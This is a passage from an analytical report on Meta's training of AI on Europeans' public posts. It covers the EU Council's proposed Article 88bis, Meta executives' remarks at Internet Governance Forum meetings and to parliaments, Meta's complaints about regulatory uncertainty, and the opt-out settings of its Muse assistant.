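On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies would not need consent but would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. The right to object would apply to all AI uses of personal data, whatever their legal basis.

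The Council's position also includes a narrower exception to the ban on using sensitive data, separate from Article 88bis. It would let such data remain in training sets if they were there only incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This exception could help Meta more than Article 88bis would, because Meta would no longer have to rely on the Cologne court's contested reading of Article 9. But keeping the data from third parties would be hard to guarantee for a model that anyone can download.

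noyb's *AI* (2026) calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation" and says it would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That claim is too strong if companies must still pass the balancing test. But noyb is right that the reference to the right to object adds nothing for people whose data a company already uses on the basis of legitimate interests, as Meta does. An article that names AI training would also give companies a stronger starting position in court.

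Several governments objected. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Germany had wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was hardly one for stricter privacy law.

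As of early December 2026, the article is not law. It is separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and cannot negotiate with the Council until it has done so. Its two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 proposed amendments to work through, and they disagree strongly. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

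## Claybaugh's forum appearances and Meta's case against regulatory uncertainty

While European regulators were working out how the GDPR applied to AI training, Claybaugh spoke at two meetings of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations event where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy but make no binding rules. Meta was arguing at the time, in announcements and an open letter, that unpredictable regulators were depriving Europeans of good AI. Some of Claybaugh's remarks overlap with that argument, but she did not set it out in full at either meeting.

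### Riyadh, December 2024

Claybaugh spoke at a workshop on risk-based AI rules. According to the captions in the IGF's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), she said that Meta had built its checks for AI risks on top of its existing checks for privacy risks. She also said that when Meta gathered data for its language models, it was "going out of our way to not collect personal data", and that it removed any it found.

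Three months earlier, she had told Australian senators that Meta trained on people's public posts, many of which are personal data under the GDPR. In Riyadh she may have used "personal data" more narrowly, to mean details such as phone numbers and home addresses, or she may have been thinking only of material from the wider web. But anyone in the audience who took the term in its legal sense would have misunderstood what Meta trains on.

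She then turned to Europe, where she said the balance between innovation and privacy was "really at a tension point". AI needs data, but the law limits its use. She added that companies "may not be able to implement data subject rights" for large language models as they do elsewhere. Data subject rights are a person's rights over information about them, such as the right to see it, correct it or have a company delete it.

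Claybaugh was right that deleting personal data from a finished model is impractical. But a company can easily respect an objection it receives before training starts, so the technical problem she described is no reason to refuse people an objection form.

Noura Alhakbani, a vice dean at King Saud University, described the same problem later in the session. She compared training to baking a cake, where a cook can leave out an ingredient before mixing but can't remove it after baking, and said regulation should therefore begin when the data go in. Claybaugh said only that the tension "has to be grappled with", which could mean stricter rules before training or weaker rights after it.

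She was clearer about new laws, warning against putting a whole new AI regime on top of existing ones. She asked what was "net new" about AI that existing laws, such as those on job and housing discrimination, did not already cover. In her closing remarks, she suggested that countries agree on a floor and add to it as needed. She did not say whether the floor should include a right to object to AI training.

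### Norway, June 2025

Claybaugh next spoke at the forum in Lillestrøm on June 25, 2025, four weeks after Meta began training on EU users' posts. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, she began by saying there was "no lack of governance" in AI. After saying that people had discussed risk, she asked, "Can we talk about opportunity?"

She also said there was "kind of a consensus" among important EU policymakers that "maybe we went too far". This was her account of their thinking, and it concerned the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, rather than the GDPR. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the Diplo Foundation, agreed that the EU had probably gone too far with the Act, and the EU amended it in 2026. But a country could regret a detailed AI law and still want strict limits on the use of personal data.

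Jhalak Kakkar, executive director of the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false sense of dichotomy". Kakkar said the two had to go together from the start, perhaps through light-touch audits and impact assessments. Otherwise, governments would find out about harms only after companies had built their products around them.

When a moderator put this objection to Claybaugh, she replied, "I guess I would agree, to be provocative." She said she wanted people to consider risks and benefits together, because the debate about advanced AI had become "overweighted in one direction". Kakkar also wanted to discuss innovation and risk together, but she wanted governments to start requiring some checks now.

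Claybaugh then made her main legal argument, that laws on copyright, data use, misinformation and safety existed before ChatGPT, and that people should ask whether those laws were "fit for purpose or not" instead of "seeking to regulate the technology". In *UN Internet Governance Forum Tackles AI Regulation*, Magid (2025) describes her as warning against "rushing to regulate" the technology, a milder objection than the one in the transcript.

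There is a good case for starting with existing law. The GDPR applied to AI training even though its drafters had not planned for large language models, and a new statute might have repeated its requirements or conflicted with them. But anyone who argues this must accept that regulators will apply old laws to new products, sometimes in ways that companies dislike. Reviewing whether existing law is adequate can also lead to stricter law. Australia's Privacy Act is decades older than ChatGPT and does not include a right to object, which could easily count as a gap.

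Kakkar agreed that many existing laws were relevant but said they often needed amending. The main example was competition law, which had worked poorly against internet platforms that charge users nothing and gain an advantage from the data they hold. Kakkar also said that few people had foreseen how social media would affect children, and that companies "have never been particularly adept" at regulating themselves and very often do not disclose harms they know about.

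Claybaugh did not directly answer the point about self-regulation, but she later endorsed a form of outside scrutiny. Diane Hewitt-Mills, who runs a data protection firm, suggested from the audience that companies using AI document its risks, offset them and have an independent person check the work. Claybaugh compared this to the GDPR's accountability rules. She said that documenting risks, showing how a company reduces them and letting outsiders see the results was a "proven and durable type of governance mechanism".

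She added that people still disagreed about what the risks were. The moderator, Guilherme Canela of UNESCO, replied that companies could at least disclose what they considered risky. Claybaugh said this was harder for a company that releases open models, as Meta does, because it cannot see what other people build with them. Her objection is fair for rules about how people use a model, but it doesn't apply to training data, which Meta selects itself.

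Another audience member, Kunle Olorundare of the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter, worried that the people who collect data pass on their own biases. Claybaugh answered that AI had to work for everyone, and that developers should train or fine-tune models on data as representative as possible. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Her answer would therefore allow a model to learn local expressions from posts that people volunteered.

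Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in South Africa's communications ministry, said that his country's data protection act limits the use of people's information, while the government wants to use that information "for the public good". He called this "quite a balancing act". This supports Claybaugh's view that privacy law can hinder useful technology. But a government that wants data for a public purpose has a different claim to it than a company that wants it for a commercial assistant, even if many people find the assistant useful.

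### Meta's argument about uncertainty

Meta's own complaint about Europe can be set out in three steps:

1. EU data protection authorities disagree with each other or take too long to decide.
2. Companies therefore hold back training or products.
3. Europeans therefore get AI later, and it knows less about their languages and cultures.

Meta made this case when it paused its training in June 2024. Stefano Fratta of its privacy policy team called the delay "a step backwards for European innovation". Meta said that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for now.

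A month later, Meta said it would also withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Axios explained that Meta's problem was with training on European data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

The open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024) appeared in September 2024, signed by Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson, and dozens of others. Meta coordinated it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024), and it ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times. Claybaugh did not sign it.

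The letter blamed data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use. It asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would allow AI training on European data. This was a request for permission as well as certainty. If every authority had required consent for AI training, the rules would have been clear, but Meta would have been worse off.

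### Whether regulators disagreed and delayed

The first step of Meta's argument is largely true. Even Max Schrems of noyb accepted part of it, telling Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, that Meta was "absolutely right" about conflicting views among the authorities. He added that some of their guidelines showed a poor understanding of how language models work.

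The pause seems to have come from such a conflict. noyb (2024) said the Irish regulator had initially approved Meta's plan and made a "U-turn" after other authorities apparently pushed back. Meta said the authorities had given only minimal feedback when it briefed them months earlier, and that it had addressed their points. If so, Meta had good reason to be annoyed when they asked for a delay in June.

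Meta and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) described the pause differently. Meta said the DPC had requested it on behalf of the other European authorities. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta" after "intensive engagement". Both accounts can be accurate, since a company may decide to comply with a request. The DPC had not formally banned the training.

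Some of the uncertainty also came from Meta's choice of legitimate interests as its legal basis, since reasonable regulators can disagree about the balancing test it requires. At the Australian hearing, according to TechYes, Claybaugh attributed Europe's opt-out to regulatory uncertainty there. But the right to object was one of the clearer parts of European law, even though it remained uncertain whether offering an opt-out was enough.

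### Whether Meta had to hold back

Regulatory delay stopped Meta from training on EU users' posts for about eleven months, but it is less clear that the delay required Meta to withhold products. Meyer reported that X had also stopped training on Europeans' personal data and that LinkedIn had not tried to, but that both still offered AI features in Europe. Meta argued that an assistant without European knowledge wasn't worth launching. That was a commercial judgment, which Meta reversed when it launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on EU users' posts.

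The regulatory uncertainty also did not rule out every Llama release in the EU. The Decoder reported that the EU would still get a text-only version of Llama 3, but not the later multimodal models. Meta may have thought images carried greater legal risk, which would be understandable given how much a photo can reveal.

According to DailyAI, Schrems said that Meta had "every option to roll out AI based on valid consent" and chose not to. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* also notes noyb's view that Meta could have asked for consent. Schrems compared Meta's announcement to "collective punishment", because the whole continent would lose a product if some Europeans insisted on their rights.

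Meta answered that legitimate interests struck the best balance for using public data "at the scale necessary to train AI models". Schrems was right that Meta had another option. It could have launched the assistant, trained it on the posts of people who agreed, and sought approval for the rest later. But this would not have given Meta the same dataset or removed every legal doubt.

### What Europeans lost

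Europeans got Meta's assistant later than Americans, but other companies' assistants were available to them. Meta warned of Europeans being left behind, and in the same statement said that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If so, Europeans could already use models trained on European material.

The withheld Llama models may have been a bigger loss. The open letter pointed out that organisations can download open models and run them on their own computers, without sending data to another company. A hospital in Lisbon that wanted to analyse scans this way would have lost a useful option that could have protected its patients' privacy. But Meta decided to withhold the models, so the regulators were at most partly responsible.

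The letter's warning that the next open models "won't understand or reflect European knowledge, culture or languages" is too strong, because books, newspapers, parliamentary records and other websites contain plenty of European knowledge and formal language. Public posts are probably most useful for slang, jokes and local references, which those sources cover less well. Meta's June statement did not compare models trained with and without public posts.

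### Supporting the GDPR but objecting to its use

Claybaugh praised the GDPR's model of accountability in 2025, a year after Meta had protested how regulators applied the law. These positions can be compatible, because a company can support written risk assessments and outside review while complaining that the reviewers contradict each other or raise objections too late. The harshest complaints also came from Meta's statements and the open letter rather than from Claybaugh.

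Outside review has little value if the reviewer can't say no. In Norway, Claybaugh spoke of making risk assessments "viewable to some set of external parties". Under the GDPR, a regulator can also reject the company's reasoning and stop it from using the data. When the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, it was holding the company to account in much the way the law intended. The delay also gave users a better objection form and more time to use it.

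Meta's complaint about timing therefore fits well with Claybaugh's praise. Its suggestion that the authorities should decide to allow the training fits less well, because Meta is assuming the result of the review.

### Data and privacy promises in 2026

In February 2026 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, gave evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the uncorrected transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that British law gives people a right to see the information Meta holds about them, and that Meta had extended tools for this to users worldwide because it thought this was "a responsible and good thing to do".

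Meta has sometimes given everyone a privacy tool that only some countries require, but it had not done so with the option to object to AI training. In November 2025, PolitiFact found that Americans could not opt out if they posted publicly. One likely reason is that letting people object removes data from Meta's training set, whereas letting them see their data does not.

Sherman also said that Meta does not build separate AI models for Britain, France and the United States. Opt-outs can still differ by country, because Meta can leave objectors' posts out of a single worldwide dataset. A worldwide opt-out would work the same way and spare Meta from deciding who qualifies.

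When a committee member asked whether people should be able to opt out of AI altogether, Sherman said this was probably unrealistic, because AI already selects posts and filters spam. Even if so, a person can use a service that contains AI without supplying data to train it. Like Claybaugh in Norway, Sherman stressed the need for representative training data and encouraged the committee to consider how public policy could promote it.

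Claybaugh's most recent listed appearance was on May 8, 2026, on a panel about wearable devices and AI assistants. In the panel description, the organisers, not Claybaugh, wrote of consumers "actively choosing to share sensitive data" for experiences they value (Privacy Security Academy, 2026). Someone who gives an assistant their heart rate has made a more deliberate choice than someone whose old holiday photo ends up in a dataset, but they may be sharing it only to get health advice, not to help train a model.

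That July, Meta removed a feature of its Muse Image tool without waiting for a new law. The feature had let anyone generate AI images from photos on public Instagram accounts without needing the owners' consent. Meta withdrew it after three days because users objected, according to PPC Land. The removal changed what people could do with the finished tool but did not take public photos out of Meta's training data.

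In September, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails, make purchases and carry out other tasks. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train AI, and that Muse does not share their conversations with Meta's advertising systems. Meta also planned a version for later in the year that would encrypt each user's data with a key only that user holds. If this works as described, Meta would be unable to read the conversations or train on them.

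Meta launched Muse first in the United States, where no general federal privacy law required a training opt-out, but the company had a commercial reason to offer one. Fried (2026) points out in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* that a personal assistant is of little use if people don't trust it with their emails and finances. Zuckerberg expects Muse to make money by taking a small fee from transactions, so it depends less on data for advertising.

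Fried notes that Muse allows training on interactions unless the user turns it off, and that some of its protections do not cover people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. The opt-out in Meta's announcement does not cover public posts, so an American could keep a private request to Muse out of the training data but not a public holiday photo.

These settings also don't protect people near someone who is wearing a Meta device. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, told Fried that products with built-in microphones and cameras threaten the privacy of people "just trying to live their lives". Encryption might stop Meta from seeing a recording, but passers-by would still have no say in whether the wearer makes one.
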